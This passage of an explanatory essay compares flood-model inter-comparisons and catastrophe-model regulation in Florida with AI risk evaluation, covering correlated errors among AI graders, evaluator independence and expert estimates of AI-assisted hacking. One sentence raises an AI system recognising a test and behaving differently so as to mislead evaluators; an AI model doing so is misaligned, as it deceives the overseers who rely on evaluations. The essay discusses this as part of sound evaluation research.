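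Modelled flood maps and satellite images sometimes differ because they show different things. *EuroFlood* (2026), which presents an index of satellite flood records, compared 110 observed floods with modelled maps of the 10-year river flood. In the median case, only 41% of the observed flooding lay inside the modelled area. But the maps exclude small rivers, coastal floods and heavy rain that pools before reaching a river, so much of the flooding outside the modelled area may be of a kind the model was not meant to cover. One response to imperfect observations is to use more than one set, as *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026) does when it tests a satellite mapping method on 19 floods against two independent reference products.

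### Eight models in China

*Comparison of estimates of global flood models for flood hazard* (Aerts, Uhlemann-Elmer and colleagues, 2020) extended the method used for Africa to China and added two models from companies that serve insurers, KatRisk and JBA. Estimates of the flooded area and the economic output exposed to flooding differed by up to a factor of four. For the 100-year river flood, the agreement index across seven models was 0.29, the same as the overall figure for Africa. CaMa-UT and ECMWF again differed by up to a factor of two. Finding this on a second continent strengthens the case that their inputs caused the difference.

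Three of the models, Fathom, KatRisk and JBA, could also simulate flooding directly from heavy rain. Their combined maps of river and rain flooding had a higher agreement index, 0.38. Aerts and colleagues attributed this to the models having a similar level of detail and including similarly small rivers. The smaller number of maps may also have raised the index. If every map shows flooding in the same core area and in an equally large area that no other map shows, the index is 0.25 for three maps but only 0.125 for seven. Indices for groups of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

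The models differed in the smallest rivers they included. JRC's maps covered only rivers that drain more than 5,000 square kilometres, while Fathom's river maps included those that drain as little as 50. Agreement was low on the island of Hainan, which some models left out altogether. Bernhofen (2022), in *Global flood model assessment and flood risk evaluation*, later estimated how many people globally are exposed to floods from rivers of different sizes, and found that the choice of minimum river size significantly affects the total. Two models can therefore disagree about how many people are at risk even if both are right about the rivers they include.

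The results for CIMA-UNEP changed because its map of China was coarser, with cells about 1 kilometre across, compared with 90 metres for Africa. Relative to the other models, it showed about twice as large a share of China flooded as of Africa. Its developers had already found, in 22 areas of East Asia, that making the cells this much larger doubled the flooded area on average. Anyone citing a result from this model therefore needs to know which version of the map it came from.

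Aerts and colleagues also applied the same estimates of flood defences to all the maps. For the 20-year flood, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates of flooded land fell from 6.2 to 1.3 percentage points, because the defences removed most of the flooding from every map. The agreement index also fell, meaning that the maps agreed less about where the remaining water would go. The researchers did not compare any of the maps with real floods, and said they could not judge the quality of the individual models.

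A more recent study, *Varying flood exposure due to uncertain data of flood hazard* (Shao et al., 2025), combined five maps of the 100-year flood in China with five population maps to test how much the population data matter. Across the 25 combinations, between 183 million and 516 million people lived in the flooded area. Changing only the flood map moved the total by 239 to 314 million, whereas changing only the population map moved it by 25 to 94 million. The flood maps caused more of the disagreement nationally, although the population maps mattered more in parts of the mountainous west.

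In all 25 combinations, the flooded area's share of China's population was between 2.3 and 3.5 times as large as its share of the country's land. A government could therefore be more confident that people are concentrated on floodplains than in any one estimate of how many are at risk. The five flood maps came from models that Trigg and colleagues had already compared in Africa, so the study cannot show whether newer models agree more closely.

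### What users could do with the results

When the Global Flood Partnership discussed the Africa comparison at its 2016 conference, users said they wanted to know which models worked best in which places and for which purposes, and did not expect perfect models. The comparisons gave them part of the answer by measuring how much the models disagreed, showing where they disagreed most, and tracing some of the disagreement to runoff, river size and map detail. Trigg and colleagues concluded that the models were "currently not interchangeable", because repeating an analysis with a different model could lead to very different action.

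Aerts and colleagues turned this into advice for choosing a map. A user should first check whether the map includes flood defences and, where relevant, flooding from heavy rain, and whether it covers small enough rivers in enough detail. The user should then consider the quality of the weather or river data and the structure of the model. This advice is practical for a planner beside a large river in a confined valley, where the models agreed fairly well and Bernhofen and colleagues had tested them. A planner in the Nile delta would learn that the choice of model matters a great deal, but would have no scores from a delta flood to help choose one.

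## When does agreement between models count as evidence?

The six flood models of Africa agreed closely about which land would flood near the meeting of the Niger and the Benue. Their agreement is good evidence only if they would probably have disagreed had the result been wrong. Even groups that work separately can reach the same wrong result if they all start from the same faulty map. So people often ask whether assessments are "independent", which can mean at least three things.

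### Errors, institutions and access

Two assessments have independent errors if a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the other more likely. An institution is independent if it has no stake in the result, and whether it has one depends partly on who pays it. Access is independent if a company does not control who tests its product or on what terms.

Each of these can exist without the others. Suppose an AI developer invites a business partner to assess its new system, and the partner designs its own threat scenarios and tests. The two companies' errors may be unrelated, although both want the product to succeed and the developer controls the partner's access. If a university with no stake in the result did the assessment instead, using the developer's tests and software, it would probably repeat the developer's errors and would still need the developer's permission. Some developers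 publish their AI systems for anyone to download. A competitor can test such a system without permission, but it has a stake in the result, and if it uses a popular public benchmark, its assessment shares that benchmark's flaws with every other assessment that uses it.

The developers in the flood comparisons had a stake in how their own models performed, so the value of agreement between the models depended heavily on whether their errors were independent. Statisticians can quantify that independence.

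### How much does another model add?

Suppose N assessments estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely they scatter. Each pair of errors has a correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average is:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] ÷ N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)r] ÷ N

The first term in the brackets adds up the scatter of the individual assessments, and the second adds the overlap between every pair. With unrelated errors the result is σ²/N, so each new assessment helps. The effective number of assessments is the number with unrelated errors that would give the same variance:

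N_eff = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)r]

Six flood models with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 6 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.7. A hundred such models would have an effective number of 1.98. As more models are added, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is 2. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which twelve evaluators with a correlation of 0.9 have an effective number of about 1.1.

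The formula describes only the scatter of the errors. If every assessment also has the same bias, b, averaging does not reduce it at all:

average squared error = b² + σ² ÷ N_eff

If six estimates of flood depth each have a typical scatter of 40 centimetres and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging them reduces the scatter to about 31 centimetres. If a mistake in the terrain data also makes all six 50 centimetres too low, averaging does not reduce that error, even with hundreds more estimates that share the mistake.

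Comparing the members of an ensemble cannot reveal a common error such as a shared bias, which cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from another. Correlated errors partly cancel too. The expected variance among the estimates is only σ²(1 − r), so the group appears more reliable as its members share more of their error. The six estimates in the example would typically differ from their average by about 28 centimetres, which makes them look more accurate than they are. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes that when AI systems grade other AI systems, the graders' scores and disagreements cannot identify a common error without an outside reference or further assumptions.

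### Six models, one terrain survey

The six flood models of Africa show how hard it is to judge from a description of models whether their errors are correlated. All six take their ground heights from the same Space Shuttle survey, and their rivers from HydroSHEDS, a network derived from that survey. Trigg and colleagues wrote that the groups had developed the models "mostly independently" and that the models had "very few shared components". That is a fair description of the methods, although CaMa-UT and ECMWF share a hydraulic core.

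The shared terrain data probably matter most in forested wetlands, where the survey's radar picked up vegetation as well as the ground. Land there may appear higher than it is, so if all six models show it as dry, the same error may be the reason. In a steep-sided valley, the same error in height would move the edge of the flood only slightly, so agreement there is more convincing. The groups used different processed versions of the survey, and the processing may have removed some of the error from some of the models.

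Trigg and colleagues could not calculate r because they compared the maps with each other, not with real floods. Bernhofen and colleagues later used satellite images to make the comparison with real floods, but for only three areas. The correlation of 0.5 used above is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for these models.

Shared data weaken the evidence from disagreement much less than the evidence from agreement. If two maps give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, whatever they have in common. The main finding from Africa was that the models disagreed, and that finding holds even if the models were not independent. The disagreement is more striking because they started from the same terrain data.

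The hydrological models that supply runoff to flood models also overlap in their equations. In *Understanding each other's models*, Telteu, Müller Schmied and colleagues (2021) examined 16 global water models and found that developers often use similar equations for the same process, but adjust them or choose different parameter values.

### The debate over climate models

Climate scientists have debated this problem because they cannot check a projection for 2100 against observations and often look to agreement between models instead. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, made a rough survey of six leading journals. They found 118 articles since 1990 that relied on such agreement to support their results, but hardly any work on how to judge whether the models were independent. They argued that agreement without independence confirms nothing,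 just as nobody is surprised when two very similar microscopes show the same image.

Pirtle and colleagues also drew on the history of climate modelling. New groups commonly began with a version of another group's program, and some were founded by former students of the original groups. Few wrote a climate model from scratch, because it was expensive and slow. Models at separate institutions could therefore be derived from the same program. The paper listed other possible links between models, including shared physical assumptions, simplifications and tuning data.

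This ancestry is visible in the models' output. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, describe earlier work by Masson and Knutti showing that climate models with shared code resemble each other far more than those without. Annan and Hargreaves also ran a small test with 25 simulations, including nine pairs from the same institutes. The task was to identify one model's output among 24 unlabelled sets. A blind guess has about a 4% chance of being right. If a researcher could see the output of the other model from the same institute and favoured the sets closest to it, the typical probability given to the right answer rose to 9%. The paired models were therefore not independent, although knowing one's output was far from enough to identify the other's.

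Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, questioned giving every climate model equal weight. He cited estimates that an ensemble of about 25 models behaved like only five to ten independent ones. He attributed this partly to shared code and partly to how groups choose what to submit. Most submit only their best model, tuned to the same observations, and when nobody can measure a quantity, it is easier to be near everyone else's estimate than far from it. He wrote that some results are "perfectly robust... yet wrong", and thought that scientists would learn more from an extreme model that might fail than from another one in the middle.

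Annan and Hargreaves object that an effective number can itself create false confidence. Their example comes from *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (2010), in which Pennell and Reichler estimated that one ensemble contained about eight effectively independent models. If each of the eight were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of all of them erring in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. The ensemble's range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, 2.1 to 4.4 °C, would then have about a 99% chance of including the true value. Annan and Hargreaves consider this unrealistic, because all climate models have some of the same limitations. The calculation allows for correlated scatter but assumes no shared bias.

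In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker considered whether agreement between models could show that a prediction is likely to be true, justify much greater confidence in it, or make the existing evidence for it more secure. She concluded that none of the arguments she examined established any of these for the climate models of the time, though similar arguments might succeed in other fields. One reason to remain cautious is that research groups share literature, ideas about how to represent physical processes, and the data they use for evaluation (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019, *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*).

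### What agreement can rule out

The best case for relying on agreement is limited to models that share a central assumption but simplify the world in different ways. The biologist Richard Levins, whom Pirtle and colleagues quote, proposed studying a problem with several such models. If they all give the same result, it probably does not come from any one simplification. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* applies a similar argument to climate models. When agreement shows that a result comes from the models' common core, evidence for that core also supports the result.

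Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models differ in the part most likely to be wrong. In the English test with 16 hollows, for example, the programs used different numerical methods but the same equations and ground heights, so their agreement was evidence only for the methods.

Two models can also resemble each other because both are right. Annan and Hargreaves found two climate models, one from a French centre and one from an American centre, that had unusually similar temperature patterns but no obvious common origin. Giving them less weight just because they agree could discard good evidence. Annan and Hargreaves instead start from the statistical definition of independence. Two reports are independent, given the truth, if seeing one would not help someone who already knew the truth to predict the other.

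The definition lets us calculate how much evidence a second opinion adds. Suppose an evaluator gives the all-clear to 90% of the AI systems that lack a dangerous capability and 30% of those that have it. One all-clear triples the odds that a system lacks the capability. A second, from an equally good evaluator with independent errors, triples them again, to nine times the original odds. If the second evaluator always repeats the first one's answer, its report does not change the odds.

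In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier argues that when agreement is unreliable, the problem lies in the question rather than the models, because agreement is a reliable sign only when the competing hypotheses exclude each other. A town either floods or stays dry, so if all the models predict a flood, their agreement is evidence against its staying dry. Their agreement is weaker evidence about whether the river or the rain is the greater danger, because both may be dangerous.

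### AI graders that make the same mistakes

AI evaluators often have thousands of answers to score, so many use another AI system as a grader. A panel of graders from several companies is less independent than it looks. When researchers tested graders on questions with known answers, the graders' errors overlapped considerably.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied hundreds of AI systems' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 systems, when two systems both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors were more similar among systems from the same company, and also among accurate systems from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as systems become more capable,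 and that AI graders favour systems similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this is because graders accept mistakes they would have made themselves, and so overstate the accuracy of weaker systems.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the effective-number formula to such a panel. Nine AI systems from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the systems' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent systems. Adding more systems with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent systems would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

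Some of this overlap could arise because certain questions are hard for everyone. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the questions according to how much the people had disagreed on them, then simulating independent graders within each group. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, while the real panel was right 72% of the time. Difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% with finer groups. Asking the graders to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

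Adding weaker members can also make a panel worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 AI systems was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single system scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one system gave the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports 282 shared errors on 4,264 questions, compared with about 45 expected if errors were independent.

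Choosing graders from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but it may help little. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a lower correlation may not be enough. If two graders wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept it is:

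P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first part depends only on how often each grader errs, so a more diverse pair can still do badly if its members are inaccurate. With one method of reading the systems' internal activity, pairing different families of AI systems reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both graders accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

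Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key. They asked each system about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two systems label both claims true, they must share an error. Flood analysts used a similar check when they noticed that water had disappeared from one developer's results. But testing opposite claims misses systems that consistently label the false claim true and the true one false, and these may be the more convincing graders.

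### From graders to risk assessments

Organisations that assess dangerous capabilities can share more than an AI grader. If they use the same benchmark, a wrong answer in its key affects all of them. A fault in shared software can do the same without anyone noticing. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes faults on two public leaderboards that all looked like ordinary results, including a grader that had not run and an action recorded for an AI system that never took it. An AI system that recognises a test and behaves differently could mislead every evaluator, even if they share no tools.

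Evaluators seldom need to average their conclusions. They are more concerned that they will all miss the same dangerous capability, and Gorbett and colleagues' formula also applies to this risk. Suppose each of two organisations has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If their errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's graders, both miss it about 10% of the time. The second organisation would still be worth having because it halves the risk of a miss, but it would be much less reassuring than if the errors were independent.

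Shared errors are less of a problem when evaluators compare two AI systems than when they judge one against a threshold. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied AI systems that imitated survey respondents in different countries, and found that they shared 58% of the variance in their errors. About two thirds of this shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when the researchers compared one country with another. Similarly, a test that underestimates every AI system by the same amount could still show which of two is more capable, but not whether either had crossed a fixed threshold, which is what the developers' safety frameworks require.

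The correlation of 0.39 comes from graders of short texts, and the right value for risk assessments could be higher or lower. None of these studies measured how often separate organisations make the same mistakes about dangerous capabilities. Organisations that use different experts, threat scenarios and elicitation methods might make errors that are much less correlated than those of AI graders. To find out, several organisations would have to assess many of the same AI systems, and researchers would need a trustworthy record of what each system could do.

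## What happens when flood models are trade secrets?

To measure how often assessors make the same mistakes, researchers need each assessor's results on the same cases. These results can be difficult to get for commercial flood models. The companies that sell the models to insurers, banks and property websites decide what outsiders may see, as AI developers do with their own systems.

Commercial secrecy had already shaped the comparison of six global models, since Trigg and colleagues chose Africa partly to encourage developers to take part. The Willis Research Network, which has ties to an insurance broker, funded the work, but the comparison did not include the models that insurers use. Trigg and colleagues hoped that later rounds would include them, and the comparison in China added two.

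Insurers need estimates of financial loss as well as flood maps. A catastrophe model simulates many possible storms and floods, estimates the depth of water at each building, and uses a damage function to convert that depth into a cost. The average cost over all the simulated years is the average annual loss, which insurers use to set prices. A house with a 1% chance each year of a flood costing $50,000, and no other risk, has an average annual loss of $500. Two companies can estimate the same flood depths and still calculate different losses if their damage functions differ.

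### Nine requests for data

For *Climate risk companies don't always agree*, Chegwidden, Koerth and Freeman (2024) of the nonprofit CarbonPlan asked nine companies for risk scores at 342 addresses and told them how they would use the data. Only two, Jupiter Intelligence and XDI, supplied any. Four declined, including First Street and Verisk, and three never replied or stopped replying. Some of those that declined worried about how the researchers would present or evaluate their data. First Street pointed to its public website, but the site's terms appeared to prohibit this use, and the company did not answer a request for permission.

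Some of these companies have been more open with other researchers. First Street and two of the companies that had not responded to CarbonPlan took part in a survey of 13 vendors that Paisley and Nelson (2025) ran for the Climate Financial Risk Forum. A banker chaired the working group that supported the survey, and the vendors may have been more willing to help because potential customers were asking.

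The CarbonPlan team compared coastal flood scores for 90 New York City schools. By 2100, Jupiter's scores rose at 53% of the schools and XDI's at 23%. Both rose at 21%, which covers nearly all the schools where XDI's rose, so the companies disagreed more about how many schools faced a growing risk than about which ones. Their rankings of the schools had a correlation of 0.55. For river flooding at post offices elsewhere in the state, the correlation was only 0.19, though both companies rated most of those sites as low risk.

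Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions. XDI scored the share of a building's value at risk on a three-point scale, while Jupiter scored measures such as flood depth on a five-point scale. Chegwidden and colleagues wanted a nationwide comparison with public data and methods, and thought regulators would have to require it because companies would not take part voluntarily.

### Two maps of Los Angeles

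First Street supplied data to university researchers studying Los Angeles, under a contract that barred them from sharing it. *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management* (Schubert, Mach and Sanders, 2024) compared First Street's maps with the researchers' own model, PRIMo. PRIMo uses ground heights at 3-metre intervals and estimates levee heights from laser surveys. First Street's model runs on a 30-metre grid and relies on assumptions about how much protection the levees provide. The researchers also ran a version, PRIMo-Drain, that adds 153,280 street drains.

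The countywide totals were fairly close. First Street's map placed 495,000 people in the path of the 100-year flood, and PRIMo's placed 425,000. Across the county's 85 municipalities, however, the two estimates of exposed population typically differed by a factor of four, or seven when the researchers used PRIMo-Drain instead. For property exposed to the 20-year flood, First Street and PRIMo differed 18-fold.

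These differences partly cancelled out, so the county totals concealed them. First Street's map showed about three times as much flooded land in the foothills as PRIMo's, but only about half as much along the main river channels. The model agreement index, the measure used for Africa, was 0.24 for the 100-year flood, and 0.20 with PRIMo-Drain. People in disadvantaged neighbourhoods were somewhat more exposed to the 100-year flood than others in PRIMo's results, but somewhat less exposed in First Street's. A city trying to direct flood protection to poorer areas could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which map it used.

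Schubert and colleagues thought PRIMo was probably more accurate but could not be sure. Two of the three researchers own shares in another flood-risk company. First Street's Jeremy Porter told Smart Cities Dive, a news site, that the models were simply different. He added that the researchers had used a version of First Street's model that was several years old, although the current one might not differ greatly. First Street had compared both maps with federal flood claims in the city of Los Angeles and found its own matched slightly better. Sanders replied that claims are an imperfect guide, because many Californians with flood insurance live outside flood zones and buy it to cover mudslides.

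Each side had therefore judged its own model favourably, using evidence it had chosen. PRIMo's extra detail is a good physical reason to prefer it in a city, and Antonia Sebastian, a flood researcher outside the study, agreed that the detail should help in theory. But Los Angeles has not had a very severe flood for a long time, so neither side could test its map against a recent one.

### Two prices for the same house

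In *Model Risk in Physical Risk Models* (2026), Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and Wylie of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia compared First Street's estimates with those of another vendor, CoreLogic, for about 83 million single-family homes. The vendors' average estimates of yearly flood loss were close, at 0.055% of a home's replacement cost for CoreLogic and 0.058% for First Street.

The two vendors disagreed about which homes would suffer the losses. Their flood estimates for the same home differed by an average of 0.090% of its replacement cost, or $222 a year, which is larger than either vendor's average estimate. The largest possible average gap was 0.113%, the sum of the two averages, which would have required every home with any risk in one model to have none in the other. The actual gap was about 80% of that maximum. With hurricane wind and wildfire included, the average gap was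 $322 a year, roughly the size of each vendor's average estimate for the three hazards combined. For one home in a hundred, the gap exceeded about $5,600.

Amornsiripanitch and colleagues then averaged the estimates over larger areas and concluded that this did not substantially reduce the disagreement, though for flooding the correlation between the vendors' estimates rose from 0.20 for individual homes to 0.34 for neighbourhoods and 0.53 for counties. Even at county level, one vendor's estimates account for only about 28% of the variation in the other's (0.53²).

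The researchers did not say which vendor was more accurate. They also examined 9.5 million homeowner's insurance policies, which cover wind and fire but not floods. Premiums were almost ten times as sensitive to CoreLogic's estimates as to First Street's. This suggests that many insurers rely on CoreLogic's model or similar ones and give little weight to the disagreement. If so, an error in CoreLogic's model could affect many insurers at once, even though each sets its own prices.

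### Comparing estimates with past claims

The federal flood insurance programme has records of actual losses and publishes some of the estimates that vendors prepare for it. *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) used both to compare seven models. It divided the average annual loss by the amount insured to compare models applied to different sets of homes.

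Three models that the programme uses, from Verisk, KatRisk and Moody's RMS, gave an average loss of $1.80 for every $1,000 insured. Claims from 1978 to 2024, adjusted for inflation and for growth in the number of policies, came to $1.74. The match is encouraging, but it depends on which floods and which years are counted. Dusseau and colleagues left out simulated floods rarer than the 150-year event because the claims record contained nothing rarer. Including those floods raises the models' average to $2.63, and counting only claims since 2000 raises the claims figure to $2.37. The match would also be less impressive if the vendors had tuned their models to the same claims.

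First Street's loss estimate was 1.5 times the other vendors' average in officially designated flood zones. For all single-family homes in the country, it was 2.9 times an estimate based on KatRisk's model. Dusseau and colleagues concluded that First Street probably overestimates losses, but they could not identify the cause without examining the software. They credited the company with disclosing more about its methods than its competitors do. The figures they criticised came from First Street's published reports, so a vendor that wants to avoid such scrutiny has a reason to publish less.

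### Who inspects the models in Florida?

Florida makes disclosure a condition of doing business. In 1995 the state set up the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to review hurricane models, and in 2014 it added flood models to the commission's remit. According to Dusseau and colleagues, no other US government regulates flood catastrophe models, and insurers in Florida may set prices only with models that the commission has reviewed. The commission's *Flood Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out the review procedure.

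The developer first submits a long document, much of it public, including the model's loss estimates and comparisons with past floods. The commission lists anything missing, and the developer must supply it by a deadline. Inspectors called the Professional Team then visit the developer. In November 2025 the team had 13 members, with expertise in meteorology, hydrology, statistics, engineering, insurance and computing. They work under contract to a state agency, so the developer does not choose or employ them.

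The inspectors can examine trade secrets, but they sign a confidentiality agreement and may not discuss them even with the commission's members. Members can attend as observers and question the developer separately. If members take notes, the developer removes any pages it thinks contain trade secrets.

Before the vote, the developer explains its secrets to the members in a closed session. The commission records the session but may not make decisions there. It votes in public and records each member's vote. State law exempts these trade secrets from the usual rules on public records and meetings. Lawmakers wanted the commission to have access to every aspect of a model, and they wanted companies to be able to submit models without fear of exposing them to competitors. If a developer withholds a required secret, the commission cannot vote on the related standards until the developer discloses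 it.

If the inspectors cannot verify that a model meets a standard, the developer can revise the model and ask for another review. A developer whose model fails the vote can appeal with new evidence. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reimburses insurers for some hurricane losses, covers the commission's expenses and staff support. This avoids the conflict of interest that would arise if developers hired their own inspectors, but the fund also has an interest in the results. It uses accepted models to set its premiums, and its chief operating officer sits on the commission.

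An inspection of Florida's public flood model shows what this access can achieve. Florida International University leads the model's development, and FIU News' *New FIU-led coastal and inland flood loss model certified by the state* (2024) describes it as accessible to the public. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report 2021 Flood Standards* (2024) reports that inspectors spent five days reviewing the model in May 2024. Much of the material arrived late, and the inspectors asked for a plan to improve the computer code.

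The inspectors also noticed that the model simulated inland flooding only from tropical cyclone rain, a serious omission because other storms can flood Florida too. The developers had stated this in their submission, but the inspectors asked how they had accounted for the other storms. The developers' first justification was insufficient, so they added a new rainfall model, which raised the estimated losses. The inspectors verified that the model met all the standards in September.

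A comparison with other models might have shown that the estimates were too low, but it could not have identified the missing storms. The inspection found them and led to a correction. A public university model is an easy case, however, because its developers have less reason than a company to hide anything.

### Accepted models that disagree

In November 2024 the commission accepted the public model and two commercial ones, from Karen Clark & Company and from Aon's Impact Forecasting, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. Dusseau and colleagues compared the Florida estimates from all three with those from two models used by the federal programme:

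| Flood model | Estimated yearly loss per $1,000 insured | Accepted in Florida by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Karen Clark & Company | $0.17 | Yes |
| Florida public model | $1.81 | Yes |
| Aon | $2.20 | Yes |
| Verisk | $2.26 | No |
| KatRisk | $2.75 | No |

Dusseau and colleagues consider the comparison valid even though the developers used different sets of homes, because all the sets draw on federal policy data. They concluded that Karen Clark & Company's figure was probably too low. The file they link to for that figure appears to be a 2020 submission under older standards, so the version accepted in 2024 may give a different result.

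The accepted models also disagreed about where the losses would occur. The closest pair, Aon's model and the public model, shared 47% of the variation in their estimates across ZIP codes. Aon's model and Karen Clark & Company's shared only 10%.

The commission's principles require that a model not be biased towards high or low results. If the figures in the table still apply, at least one accepted model falls far short of this. The commission considers each submission separately, and a model can meet the standards for data, methods and documentation while giving a very different answer from the others. Hurricane wind models had already shown a similar problem. Dusseau and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Weinkle and Pielke, which found that the uncertainty ranges of five models submitted in Florida ran from $33 billion to $192 billion for a 100-year hurricane.

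State law lets insurers use a simple average of flood models. For the three accepted models in the table, the average would be $1.39, about eight times the lowest estimate. If the lowest estimate is too low, the average is too low as well. An insurer can also use a single model, so it could report whichever assessment suits its finances, as Chegwidden and colleagues warned companies might do.

The commission also had five of its 12 seats vacant in November 2025, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems. The law reserves no seat for a hydrologist. The remaining members therefore depend heavily on the inspectors, who cannot share everything they have seen.

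Still, regulation has opened models that companies might otherwise have kept closed. Verisk declined CarbonPlan's request for data, yet Insurance Journal lists it among seven vendors with hurricane models accepted in Florida. Dusseau and colleagues compared public figures from the flood submissions and identified two likely reasons for Karen Clark & Company's low estimate. The company assumed less damage at a given depth of water, and it used a simpler method for storm surge. For inland floods 15 feet deep, it assumed a loss of 56.8% of a building's value, compared with 72% in the public model. That difference is far too small to explain a tenfold gap, so most of the gap must come from other parts of the model.

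## What would an AI comparison compare, and against what truth?

The flood models that Florida accepted gave very different estimates of the losses from the same flooding. Anyone who wants to compare AI risk assessments first has to decide what hazard they should all assess.

An AI comparison based on flood model inter-comparisons would compare evaluations rather than AI systems. A flood model is an instrument for describing a river, and the people who run it do not own the river. In an AI comparison, the evaluation corresponds to the flood model, and the AI system under test corresponds to the river.

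| In a flood comparison | In an AI comparison |
|---|---|
| The river | A snapshot, meaning one fixed version of an AI system |
| The flood model | An evaluation, including its tasks, elicitation and scoring |
| The return period | The attacker's skill, time and money in the threat scenario |
| The flood map | An estimate of what the AI system can do |
| The estimate of losses | The risk assessment, which also takes in safeguards and attackers' motives |
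| A satellite image of a real flood | No direct counterpart |

The description of the attacker in an AI risk assessment, like the return period in a flood map, determines how severe a scenario is being assessed. Two evaluators who assume attackers of different skill may disagree even if both measure well, just as two groups would if one mapped the 25-year flood and the other the 1,000-year flood.

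The snapshot matters because developers keep changing their AI systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no AI system had completed AISI's "Cooling Tower" range until a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Two evaluators who tested different versions could have reached different conclusions about this range without either making a mistake.

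### Three kinds of AI ensemble

Suppose a developer has built an AI system called Heron, and the question is whether a criminal with little training could use it to take over a company's computer network.

One option is to give Heron and seven other AI systems the same set of hacking puzzles, known in computer security as capture-the-flag exercises. If Heron solves 80% and the others solve between 30% and 70%, Heron is the best of the eight at these puzzles. This is like applying one flood model to eight rivers, which ranks the rivers but gives little indication of whether the model is right. The Frontier Model Forum warns that capture-the-flag exercises cover only limited aspects of real attacks. If the puzzles include no defenders who could notice an intruder, all eight scores share that omission, and testing a ninth system would not reveal it.

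The equivalent of a flood ensemble is to give four evaluators the same snapshot of Heron. They agree on the attacker's skill, time and money, but each builds its own practice network, chooses its own tools and prompts, and reports how often Heron takes over the network. Because they all test the same snapshot, any difference in the results must come from their methods or from chance. This measures structural uncertainty, which the first option cannot do. It is harder to arrange, although American and British government institutes have already tested an OpenAI system jointly.

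Organisers could also hold both the snapshot and the test results constant. Four analysts would receive the same file on Heron, and each would estimate the chance that the criminal succeeds against a real company. Their answers would differ only because they interpret the evidence differently.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a small exercise of this third kind in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They described a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large company and had a 25% chance of successfully creating and using malware without AI. They showed cybersecurity experts five puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest their AI system could solve. The experts worked in two separate groups, writing down a first estimate,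 discussing it and revising it.

Five experts remained after the researchers excluded two people who had misread the question. On the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%. Both experts in the other group said 33%. The first group thought criminals often lack technical skill, so an AI system this capable would help them greatly. The second thought isolated puzzles reveal little about real malware, which involves many connected problems.

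The discussions brought estimates within each group closer together but moved the two groups further apart. On that puzzle, the gap between their average estimates grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have seen close agreement and no sign of the other answer. A two-hour workshop with five people cannot show how common this is, but the result is a good reason to record each analyst's estimate before they talk to one another.

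Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, in a later exercise, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the results of a laboratory trial and each other's predictions. Because they saw both at once, it is hard to tell how much of the narrowing came from the trial results and how much from following the group.

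### Why an average can hide a capability

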